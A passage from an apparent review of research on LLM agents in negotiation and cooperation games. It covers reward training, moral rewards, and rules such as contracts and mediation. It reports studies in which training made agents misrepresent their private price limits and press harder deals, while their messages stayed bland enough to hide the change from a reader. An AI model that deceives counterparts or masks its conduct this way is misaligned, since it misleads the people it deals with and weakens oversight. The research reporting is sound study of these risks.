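When the trained agents played each other, both came from the same training run, so their scores don't show whether agents from different runs would cooperate. The pricing algorithms failed that test badly. Conventions may matter less in these three games because the efficient split is fairly obvious, but the games would not reveal whether agents disagree over which of two fair deals to choose, as in the dispute over Bach and Stravinsky.

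### Training on profit alone

Developers may also train agents to bargain solely for their own gain. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer model with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller. The buyer's reward was the share of the possible savings it captured. With a budget of $50 and a seller's cost of $30, buying at $35 would earn 15/20, or 0.75. No deal earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1.

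Before training, the buyer's opening offers were close to its budget. During the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open very low, and for the next eight its offers were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. It then learned to make concessions and persuade the seller. By the end, it captured more of the savings than models over ten times its size.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, also measured honesty in a game where a buyer and a seller exchange messages and offers for up to six rounds. A deal closes when the buyer's bid reaches the seller's asking price. Each side has a private price limit, and GPT-5.2 rated how honest each agent was about it, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness.

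They first tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B without further training. When both agents knew both limits, they split the gains almost evenly. When only one agent knew both, it scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, which means it made misleading claims more than it told outright lies. Despite this deception, the uninformed side usually got the better deal, contrary to what bargaining theory predicts. With Opus 4.7, for instance, uninformed buyers got 69% of the available gain and informed sellers got 28%.

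Reinforcement learning made the agents much better at taking money from their partners. Training Qwen3-8B as a buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain and its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. In the more extreme case, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have been better off making no deal.

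When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices favored the seller, fewer deals closed, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the amount available. In the example they examined, the model's messages stayed as bland as before training, while its offers went past the other side's limit. As in Trust-and-Split, someone reading only the messages would have missed much of the change.

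These results are about single negotiations. The agents had no memory of earlier ones, so they could not punish a partner who had misled them before.

### Moral rewards

Another option is to change the agent's reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Its partner either played tit-for-tat or was another learner. One reward, based on utilitarian ethics, was the sum of both players' points. Another, based on duties, was a penalty for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round.

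Moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other simple games, so the model had learned more than a response to one set of payoffs.

Under the utilitarian reward, the agent has no reason to retaliate against a defector, because cooperating still raises the total points. Morri and colleagues' cooperative policy and Piche and colleagues' exploited cooperators had the same weakness. The duty-based penalty discourages betrayal but doesn't affect what the agent does after its partner defects. Tennant and colleagues also combined this penalty with the agent's own points, which gives the agent a reason to protect itself. To deter betrayal, the penalty must then exceed the 1 point that a player gains by defecting on a cooperator.

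### Changing the game instead of the agent

Moral rewards and Advantage Alignment both depend on developers choosing to use them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for rules that would make selfish models cooperate without further training. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. They told each model to maximize its own points in the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust-based investment game and a three-player game about paying for a shared good.

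When the models played each game only once, all of them except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. How often early models cooperated is therefore a poor guide to how newer ones behave in a single encounter, at least when told to pursue their own score.

The researchers then added one of four arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same players continued with an 80% chance of another round and could see the last three.
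- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round but could see a partner's recent moves. In a fuller version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players could let a mediator move for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments that depend on their moves. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a lone defector must pay its partner 2 points. Cooperating then earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector.

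The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
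| Reputation, partner's moves only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation. In practice, reputation worked poorly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record.

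Contracts had the highest average score, but the gains were uneven across models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

The results in the last column are compatible with Piche and colleagues' results, even though competition for reward increased cooperation in the first study and destroyed it in the second. Users who switch models change only how common each existing model is, and in repeated games, models that can reciprocate do well with each other and spread. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and in Piche and colleagues' repeated games, ordinary training removed the cooperation that such a population would need. Tewolde and colleagues leave open whether their arrangements would still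 work against agents trained specifically for these games.
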